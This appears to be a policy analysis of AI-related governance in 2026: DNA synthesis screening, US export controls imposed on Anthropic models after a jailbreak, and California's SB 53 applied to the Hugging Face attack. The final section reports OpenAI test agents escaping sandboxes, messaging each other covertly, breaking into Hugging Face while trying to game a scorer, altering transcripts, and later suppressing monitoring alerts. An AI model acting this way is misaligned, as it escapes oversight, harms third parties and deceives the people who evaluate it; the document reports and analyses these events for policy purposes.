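The repair was possible partly because DNA synthesis is a physical chokepoint. Tessa Alexanian, of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), points out in the podcast that a biological threat can do no harm until somebody produces it. A supplier can therefore stop a dangerous order without knowing whether the customer used an AI model. Such screening matters because anyone can download the design tools in the experiment, so restricting access to them now would achieve little. Wittmann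 also doubts that a model could reliably refuse dangerous requests, since the same design work can produce a medicine or a poison.

It also helped that a few screening programs serve much of the industry, so each repair protected many customers. The consortium's members are competitors, but they already had a forum for discussing security. In 2024 they accounted for most of the world's DNA synthesis market, according to *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Wheeler, Carter and colleagues, 2024).

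The developers also measured the failure by running the same sequences through the old and new software and counting how many each version caught, but researchers who study loss of control have no comparable measurement.

Finally, the team kept the problem quiet until there was a fix. Horvitz borrowed this practice from computer security, where researchers tell a program's makers about a flaw before they tell the public. A White House biosecurity official called this flaw the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, meaning a weakness that defenders had not known about. The team could wait because there was no sign that anyone was exploiting it.

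Reviewers at *Science* wanted details that the team considered dangerous, so the two sides agreed that IBBIS would hold the sensitive data and code in three tiers. IBBIS considers each request for access and gives reasons when it refuses. This is a better compromise than Anthropic's redaction of the evidence for its automated research forecasts, because independent scientists with a good reason can apply to check the work.

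### Where screening may not stretch

Every variant in the experiment was based on a protein already known to be dangerous. Future tools might design a protein to perform a harmful function without starting from a natural example. Such a protein could have no known relative, in which case comparing it with known threats would not help the supplier detect the danger. *Beyond sequence similarity* notes that current screening can rule out only known threats and their close variants.

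To screen orders for unfamiliar proteins, screeners would need software that predicts what those proteins do. For a long sequence, they could predict the protein's shape and compare it with the shapes of known toxins. A short fragment provides much less information, so they would probably also need to consider the customer's other orders. Wittmann and colleagues report that no such tool is ready for use, although current AI models also seem largely unable to design such proteins.

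That second limit may not last. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which scientists used AI to design complete, working genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a possible supplement to screening, developed by Google DeepMind, that puts a hidden watermark in AI-designed proteins without impairing their function. A watermark could help suppliers identify designs from responsible developers, but a criminal could use a tool that doesn't add one.

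Benchtop synthesisers let a laboratory make DNA itself, so no outside company sees the order. A manufacturer can check who buys the machine, but that is a weak substitute for checking what the buyer makes with it. The stronger solution is to build in screening that blocks unauthorised jobs, although this does not cover older machines already in laboratories.

The most immediate weakness is that many suppliers may not screen at all. Zakaria and colleagues cite IBBIS data showing that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have publicly identifiable screening. Some of the others may screen without advertising it, and many are probably small. But someone planning an attack can choose the supplier, so the consortium's majority share of the market provides less protection than it suggests. Suppliers that skip screening can also charge less and deliver sooner, which puts those that screen at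 a disadvantage.

In a test that Zakaria and colleagues describe, researchers posing as an organisation with no laboratory ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers. Thirty-six shipped them, including 12 of the 13 consortium members tested. The virus was well known, and the researchers did not need AI to disguise it. This suggests that ordinary lapses are currently a bigger problem than AI-designed proteins, and better software will not fix them unless suppliers also check their customers properly.

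### Screening rules in late 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, fifteen months after the deadline President Trump had set in an executive order. The policy replaces a 2024 framework that relied mainly on suppliers to certify themselves. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the new rules in detail.

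Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from approved suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must verify its customers and screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that NIST has verified. It must also report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

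NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test the screening tools by trying to fool them. Officials can update the tests without rewriting the policy, which is a sensible way to avoid the misspecification that has undermined other technology laws. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) warn in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that rules based only on fixed lists could quickly become obsolete as AI improves. But NIST's duties depend on funding it may not get.

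A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding immediately and be ineligible for it for up to five years. The violation can also count against the whole institution. The government can also use the False Claims Act, which prohibits defrauding the government.

The policy does not bind private buyers. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. The 1976 rules on recombinant DNA had a similar gap. Attaching conditions to grants gives the government a secure legal basis for acting quickly, but those conditions are unlikely to cover someone planning an attack.

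Suppliers with both kinds of customer may decide it is simpler to screen everyone. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, hopes they will, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on the policy. He objects that the shortest sequences remain exempt. Gigi Gronvall, of Johns Hopkins University, says the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or replace old benchtop machines.

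Two bipartisan bills in Congress could extend screening to private customers. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter in favour of compulsory screening, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and by leaders of American DNA manufacturers. Their support is useful, but they have a stake in the outcome. Large manufacturers can afford screening more easily than small ones, and an AI company may prefer rules for DNA suppliers to rules for its own models.

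A law covering every sale of synthetic DNA in the United States would also affect foreign suppliers, which would have to comply to sell to American buyers. Those buyers account for 30–40% of the world's purchases. Mehta and Hopkins think such a law could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide.

| Place | Main rules | Who must comply | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy, November 2026 | Recipients of federal life sciences funding; suppliers that want to sell to them | Takes effect in stages, fully in October 2027 |
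| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act, December 2025 | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU | Not yet law; adoption expected in 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Screening guidance, October 2024 | Nobody | Voluntary |

*Main DNA screening rules in late 2026, simplified.*

The European proposal has the widest scope of the three. It would require suppliers to report suspicious transactions and manufacturers to build screening into benchtop machines, with fines of up to 5% of a company's annual global revenue. The British guidance addresses many of the same issues, including benchtop machines, but has no comparable enforcement.

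### Slower defences

The first technical fix took a week or two, but the legal response has taken much longer. A new American policy that Trump ordered in May 2025 will not apply fully until October 2027, 29 months later. Other defences against biological weapons can take even longer.

*The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) compares biological defences with the response to Anthropic's Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding software flaws. Companies such as Mozilla used a private version to find and repair weaknesses in their own software before attackers could exploit them. A few weeks' warning may have been enough for that, but governments would need far longer to develop vaccines, stockpile protective equipment or build a system for detecting new pathogens. Leicht and Phillips-Robins conclude that governments should begin before a model with dangerous biological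 abilities appears.

Only part of DNA screening can be improved quickly. Developers can soon update the software for suppliers that already use it, but persuading or compelling the rest to adopt it takes years. If a dangerous order gets through, most of the remaining defences are slow to put in place. A government that waits for proof that AI can design a new pathogen may therefore still have time to improve its screening but not to prepare its hospitals.

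Preparations for a biological attack would also help in a natural pandemic, which is why Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospitals. The objection that governments would be spending heavily on a threat that may never arrive is therefore weaker here than for many AI rules. Screening has less value if no one ever attempts an attack, but it is much cheaper, and Zakaria and colleagues cite British and European studies which found that its likely benefits exceed its costs.

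## Export controls applied to Anthropic's models in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government issued an export control order meant to keep foreign users from accessing an AI model's hacking ability. The law behind the order was designed for goods, software and technical information that cross borders, and the government had never before used export controls to take a commercial AI product off the market. The order took effect within hours, but it cut off American companies and allied governments as well as the foreign spies it was aimed at. The government withdrew it after 18 days.

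### How export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main American law on exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the system. It keeps a list of sensitive items, each with a code, and exporters use the code and the destination to check whether they need a licence. A machine tool might need a licence for China but not for Canada. The State, Defense and Energy departments help review licence applications.

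Some controls depend on the customer instead of the item. A company may need a licence for something that is not on the list if a foreign military intelligence service is likely to use it.

An export can also take place without anything leaving the country. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a Chinese colleague in the same office, the law treats this as an export to China, known as a "deemed export". The rule does not apply when the person receiving the technology is an American citizen or permanent resident.

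BIS can also send one company a private "is informed" letter telling it that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* reports that BIS has used such letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, and that public rules have often followed. A letter is much faster than a rule because BIS does not have to publish a draft and wait for comments.

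### From chips to model weights

BIS has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, to limit the computing power available to Chinese AI developers.

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created a worldwide licensing system for chips and extended the controls to the weights of certain models by adding a new code to the list. Sending weights abroad is recognisably an export, even though they are only a file. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation". BIS formally removed most of the rule, including the code for weights, in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

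Neither measure covered people who use a computer or a model over the internet. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software on someone else's server is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. A Chinese company could therefore rent time on chips it was not allowed to buy. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to give BIS power over remote access. The bill was still pending in June.

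### Mythos and the voluntary framework

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and decided not to release it widely. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to a small group of companies that run critical infrastructure and committed $100 million to help them repair their systems. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that no regulator could have required Anthropic to limit the release.

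In May, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested that new models should need approval, as new drugs do. Other White House advisers wanted no new restrictions. President Trump was due to sign a compromise on 21 May but postponed the signing hours beforehand, saying that the compromise "could have been a blocker". *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) reports that the draft was already voluntary and that its strongest provision would have given the government 90 days with a model before launch.

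The version Trump signed on 2 June cut this to a maximum of 30 days. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), required officials to design a classified test of hacking ability within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models scored highly enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government early access to those models and work with it to select the first outside users.

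The framework avoided two problems with earlier AI rules. It was based on what a model can do, so more efficient training would not undermine it the way it undermines a compute threshold. Officials could also raise or lower the threshold without a new law. But the standard was classified, so developers could not read it, and participation was voluntary.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June, while officials were still designing the framework. It gave Mythos 5 to a few Glasswing partners for defensive work and released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that block requests related to hacking). A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 in advance and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military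 intelligence* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon soon found a "jailbreak", a way of getting past the safeguards. They prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the government.

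At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement covered access by Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available. Even with more time, sorting users by nationality would have been difficult. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that many requests reach a model through other companies' software or through AI agents. Anthropic might know which company had sent a request but not which of that company's employees had typed it.

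### The government's reason and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick wrote that there was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. He did not mention cybersecurity or the jailbreak, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in its response to concerns about the model.

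Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He indicated that such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also part of the Commerce Department.

Anthropic disputed the danger from the start. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It described the jailbreak technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It also argued that nobody yet knows how to make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would stop almost all new releases.

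The company published more detail on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Three less capable models, including one from OpenAI and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. By then, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

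Anthropic attributed the finding to how it had set its classifiers. They block plainly dangerous requests, such as those for a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones that might have a defensive purpose. As a safety margin, they also block a wide range of requests that are probably harmless. In Anthropic's view, the Amazon researchers had bypassed the classifiers only for requests within this margin and had not reached the model's dangerous abilities.

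These tests are good evidence that the reported examples added little to what hackers could already do, although they come from a company with a large financial interest in the result. Amazon and the government reviewed the same material. The tests are weaker evidence about what else the technique might have unlocked, and officials were even less able to know this three days after the release, so some alarm was reasonable. It is harder to see why the government could not have first asked Anthropic to block the technique, and it has not published an evaluation that would explain this.

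The administration had already put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Some people therefore suspected that the government had singled Anthropic out. There is no public proof of that, but the government's letter was private and stated no criteria, which did nothing to dispel the suspicion.

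### How the restrictions ended

The government soon asked a second company to limit a model's release. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to partners the offices had approved. The US government had never made such a request before a launch. OpenAI agreed, and announced the next day that it was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reported that the White House cleared the general release in early July.

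OpenAI described its restriction as voluntary. No legal order required it, but OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its two best models overnight. Kessler later told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the executive order.

On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July. In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for security risks and address them, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity.

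Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. It wrongly blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so the episode still affects users. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own experts thought well of the safeguards in place when it issued the order.

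Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal. The firm represented a company that sued over the order, but its description of the letter matches the other accounts.

### Is using a model an export?

When someone in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, the model computes an answer in a data centre, and the user receives that answer but never the weights or the source code. To call this an export, the government has to show that answering the question "releases" the model's technology to the user.

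The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the fullest published analysis, finds it a considerable stretch to treat customers' use of a model as an export. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that a person who could get at a technology has not yet received it, and that even briefly seeing an item may not count as receiving it. Access to the weights would probably count as a release, so the government had a better case against letting some of Anthropic's foreign engineers work on the models than against letting foreign customers use them.

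Commerce's best reply may be to point to distillation, in which a rival developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories do this. If enough answers amount to a copy of the model, access looks more like a transfer. The essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and a computer runs a translated version called object code. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from the object code, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

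In any case, the risk of distillation would support a much narrower order. Distilling a model takes a great many questions, so the government could have required Anthropic to limit or investigate heavy users. The risk hardly justifies cutting off a Canadian programmer who asks a few dozen questions a day.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, under which an individual answer could count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to make something on the control list. This theory fits the danger better because it depends on what the user learns. But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled item they would help someone make.

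### What the 2018 Act allows

Lutnick relied on two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the 2018 Act that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department had apparently never used it before. The other is a military intelligence regulation that lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach intelligence services in certain countries.

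The regulation was a strange basis for Lutnick's order. It names particular countries, but the order covered all foreign nationals, including those from close allies. Mayer Brown does accept that the models' hacking abilities gave the government some factual grounds to worry about foreign intelligence services.

On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked whether the Commerce Department had followed the Act's process for identifying an emerging technology, which involves other agencies and public notice (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Kessler later answered that "is informed" letters do not need the review by other departments that licences do. That may be enough to defend the use of the military intelligence regulation, but it does not clearly settle whether Lutnick could use the Act's section on emerging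 technologies without following that process.

Critics also accused the government of contradicting the executive order signed ten days earlier, which disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. The criticism has merit as a matter of policy, but the legal contradiction is less clear because the disclaimer is narrow. It provides that nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises a licensing requirement, and Lutnick claimed authority under a different law. The order also left agencies' existing powers unchanged.

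A court might have resolved some of these questions. Legion LegalTech, an American company in San Jose, sued the government on 23 June. It had built its software for lawyers on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the judge to cancel the order. One of its arguments was that the government had gone beyond what the 2018 Act allows.

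According to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so no court ruled on whether the order was lawful. Short emergency orders are hard to challenge because the government can withdraw them before a judge decides, which leaves the next company that receives one as uncertain about its rights as Anthropic was.

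| What the government controlled | Main measure | What counts as the export | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Rules since October 2022 | Shipping the chip | In force and expanding |
| Model weights | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Transferring the file | Formally rescinded in November 2026 |
| Use of a hosted model | Letter to Anthropic, 12 June 2026 | Letting a foreign national use the model | Withdrawn on 30 June 2026 |

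*Extensions of US export control to AI, simplified.*

In November 2026, BIS took a more careful approach to remote access, though for chips rather than models. Its new rule requires a licence to export advanced chips, or to transfer them within a country, if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide a large amount of computing to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The rule is public, sets a specific computing threshold (equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips), and gives companies 60 days to comment. It mostly avoids the question of whether remote use is an export, because it attaches a condition to a physical shipment that BIS already controls. No similar approach exists for a model such as Fable 5, whose developer may never ship anything.

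### How well the tool fitted the danger

The strongest argument for the export control order is that it worked quickly. The executive order's framework was voluntary and still weeks from completion, and Congress had passed no law letting a regulator stop a release. Export law was already in force, and its penalties were serious enough that Anthropic complied the same evening. There is no public evidence that anyone had used the jailbreak in an attack, so the order, unlike many controls, came before the harm.

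The shutdown could also be complete, because Anthropic kept the weights on servers it could control and customers had no copies. If Anthropic had published the weights, a letter on the third day would have achieved very little.

The order's main defect was that it restricted access by nationality, although the danger came from the model's abilities. An American criminal with a jailbroken Fable 5 could do as much damage as a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, it could have complied fully and still served the American criminal. The order protected Americans from domestic misuse only because Anthropic could not carry it out as written.

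The nationality rule also excluded people who were working to reduce the risks. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, lost access in the middle of an evaluation. The Glasswing partners, who were using Mythos 5 to find weaknesses in important systems before attackers did, had to stop for two weeks. If the models were as dangerous as the government feared, these interruptions were a serious drawback, because attackers with other tools could continue.

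The order could also do little about equivalent abilities in other models. If Anthropic's tests are right, a Chinese intelligence service could have found the same flaws with Kimi K2.7, which American export controls don't restrict in China. Withholding Fable 5 made sense only if the jailbreak might have enabled something other models could not do, and Lutnick did not claim that in his letter.

Inside Anthropic, the order applied only to foreign employees, so a team of American citizens could legally have kept using Mythos 5 for any purpose. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think some of the most serious future risks may come from internal deployment, and export law is especially poorly suited to those risks because the operators' nationality makes no difference if a model evades its operators.

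They also worry that executives might now hesitate to tell the federal government when they discover a dangerous ability in their company's next model, which they have no general duty to do. If companies come to expect a shutdown after every report, they have less reason to look for jailbreaks in their own models. They also have more reason to look for jailbreaks in competitors' models, and in this case a competitor's researchers reported the weakness.

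A published trigger would reduce this problem. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, which would score a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take the user beyond existing tools?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much work does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can someone else find it?

The Amazon technique would presumably have scored low on the first question, because weaker models could do the same work. The scale would have given officials a reason to wait, or at least something specific to dispute. But the scale would be used against the companies writing it, so a government that adopted it would need its own testers to check the scores.

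### Approval before release, as for new drugs

Hassett's proposal would have replaced emergency orders with a regular procedure. He said on 6 May that the White House was studying an order under which models would be released only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Claims Journal's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a medicine for sale in the United States only after the manufacturer has provided evidence that it is safe.

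A drug-style regulator would have corrected several faults of the June letter. It would judge a model by its effects, whoever used it, and apply the same procedure to every developer. The company would have to show that its model was safe enough, so the government would not need to learn of the problem from a competitor. Görgen adds that the FDA is a civilian agency with powers granted by Congress. It consults the public on its rules, and companies can challenge its decisions in court. He thinks the administration's plans had little in common with this, because they gave the testing to intelligence agencies that work in secret.

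Opponents think requiring approval would do too much harm. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* cites the history of propranolol, one of the heart drugs known as beta blockers. The FDA approved it in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. Experts estimate that delays to beta blockers caused thousands of deaths a year.

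The example supports Chisholm's point about regulators' lopsided incentives. It is less convincing as a forecast for AI, because most customers waiting for a new model can use the previous one, while patients in the 1960s often had no good alternative. The argument is strongest for defensive uses, because a model that finds software flaws is most valuable to defenders before attackers have anything similar.

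David Sacks objected that Chinese models would have advanced hacking abilities within six months whatever American companies did, and said the government should concentrate on making its own systems harder to attack. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, reportedly played down Hassett's remarks within the administration. If Sacks's forecast is correct, it limits what any American approval system can achieve. Approval would still have some use, because six months allows time to repair software, and Project Glasswing depended on a much shorter lead.

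A regulator working at the FDA's pace would often be judging models that their developers had already replaced. An ordinary FDA review takes about ten months, whereas Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and released Mythos 5 in June.

The phrase "proven safe" is also a problem. If no developer can rule out jailbreaks, a regulator that took the phrase literally could never approve a frontier model. The FDA, by contrast, approves drugs with known and sometimes fatal side effects when the benefits to a defined group of patients are large enough. A general-purpose model has no defined group of users, so an AI regulator would find it much harder to weigh benefits against risks.

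Approval would not remove the need for emergency powers either. If Reuters' source is correct, officials tested Fable 5 and agreed to its release, but the weakness came to light within days. Drug regulators also find problems after approving a medicine and can withdraw it, but they follow published rules and the manufacturer can contest the decision.

Some critics of the June order therefore prefer something between the two. *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* proposes letting a regulator pause a release if tests show that the model has crossed a predefined threshold, much as bank regulators use stress tests. Developers could go ahead unless the regulator found a problem, so most releases would face little delay. Anthropic complained about the letter, but it also supports a legal power to block unsafe releases under a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

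Both a pause and drug-style approval would still begin with a release, so neither would have applied to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test, before there was a product to approve.

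## California's frontier AI law, public nuisance and the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was the first serious test of SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, which took effect that January. The law lists a model evading its developer's control as one of the dangers it covers. OpenAI's agents did that, yet the state concluded that the company had no duty to report it. In November the attorney general sued OpenAI under two much older laws, against public nuisances and unfair business practices.

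### From a test to an attack

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents broke into it while trying to cheat on a test that OpenAI was running to measure how well several models could attack software. The test used a set of 898 hacking tasks called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden code. Each agent worked in a "sandbox", an isolated computer that should have kept it away from the internet and from other agents. OpenAI used fewer safeguards than on its public products because it wanted to see what the models could do.

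OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits that agents had been getting around these barriers since May, while OpenAI was training the models. They left messages for one another in shared internal software and found ways onto the internet. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the shared software, and the security team repaired it. The people leading the repair did not realise that agents had been communicating or understand what their internet access meant. OpenAI restarted the tests, and by 8 July agents were online and exchanging messages again.

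Fortune (2026) dates the attack from 9 to 13 July. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) cites the state's complaint for a duration of about two and a half days, apparently counted from 11 July, when the agents got into Hugging Face's servers.

Two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, studied the agents' records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve. They had already worked out the hidden codes by other means, but wrongly assumed that the scoring program would check how they had done it. They searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to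 fool that program. According to OpenAI, none of this could have improved their scores. Some agents found the message board and declined to take part.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous system had attacked the company, which had told the police and did not know which model was responsible. Commercial AI models had refused to help analyse the attack because their safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker, so Hugging Face used an open-weight model on its own computers.

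OpenAI received its first useful alert on 19 July. By then its agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to help cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, this was when OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public about it on 21 July.

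The damage was modest for an intrusion of this size. The agents reached five customer datasets and some internal data and credentials, but Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

### What the investigations established

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could redact confidential information from their report, but they wrote that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They did not examine the earlier escapes during training or OpenAI's response to them. There is therefore good independent evidence of what the agents did in July, but little of what OpenAI's managers should have noticed in May and June, which is likely to matter more in court.

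OpenAI blamed both the models' behaviour and its own missing safeguards. In later tests, the models were over 100 times less likely to attack computer infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. OpenAI had also left the original tests out of the system that monitors its models' written reasoning. It estimates that the current version of this system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but this is probably somewhat generous because OpenAI had improved the system with the attack in mind.

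These findings give some support to both the UN's AI panel, which saw a new kind of failure, and critics who instead saw ordinary corporate carelessness. The agents pursued a goal nobody had given them, in a test where OpenAI had switched off existing precautions.

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". It paused some training, built stronger barriers and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. As Platformer pointed out, no law required the company to publish so much detail.

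### What SB 53 makes developers report

SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also send the state regular confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, so the law covers some dangers that exist before a model is released. It relies on incident reports for sudden events.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) sets out the definitions in the bill just before its final votes. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

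- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

A developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

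OpenAI's agents had carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded the company's control, so their conduct matched two items on the list. But California said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and comparing the attack with each shows why it did not qualify.

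| Kind of critical safety incident | How the attack compares |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to model weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury | Nobody was hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | The harm was far below 50 serious casualties or $1 billion |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
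| A model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

*SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, simplified, applied to the Hugging Face attack.*

The third kind is the most striking mismatch, because a model that escapes and injures one person would trigger it, but seven hundred agents can break into a company without triggering it.

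The fourth kind does not require injury, and a lawyer could make a reasonable case that it applied. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had altered about 7% of the transcripts they checked. In the cases they saw, the agents did this to fool the automated scorer rather than OpenAI's staff, and it is unclear whether a scorer counts as part of a developer's "monitoring". The clause exempts deception in a test designed to provoke deception, but ExploitGym tests hacking, so the exemption might not have helped OpenAI. The state's conclusion is defensible, though this clause was a closer call than the other three.

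A later discovery may fit the clause better. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

### Harm triggers and risk triggers

Most of SB 53's definition uses a harm trigger, which takes effect only after somebody has suffered an injury or loss. A risk trigger takes effect when evidence shows that harm has become more likely. Aviation authorities use risk triggers when they investigate near collisions between airliners, because similar incidents may end in a collision.

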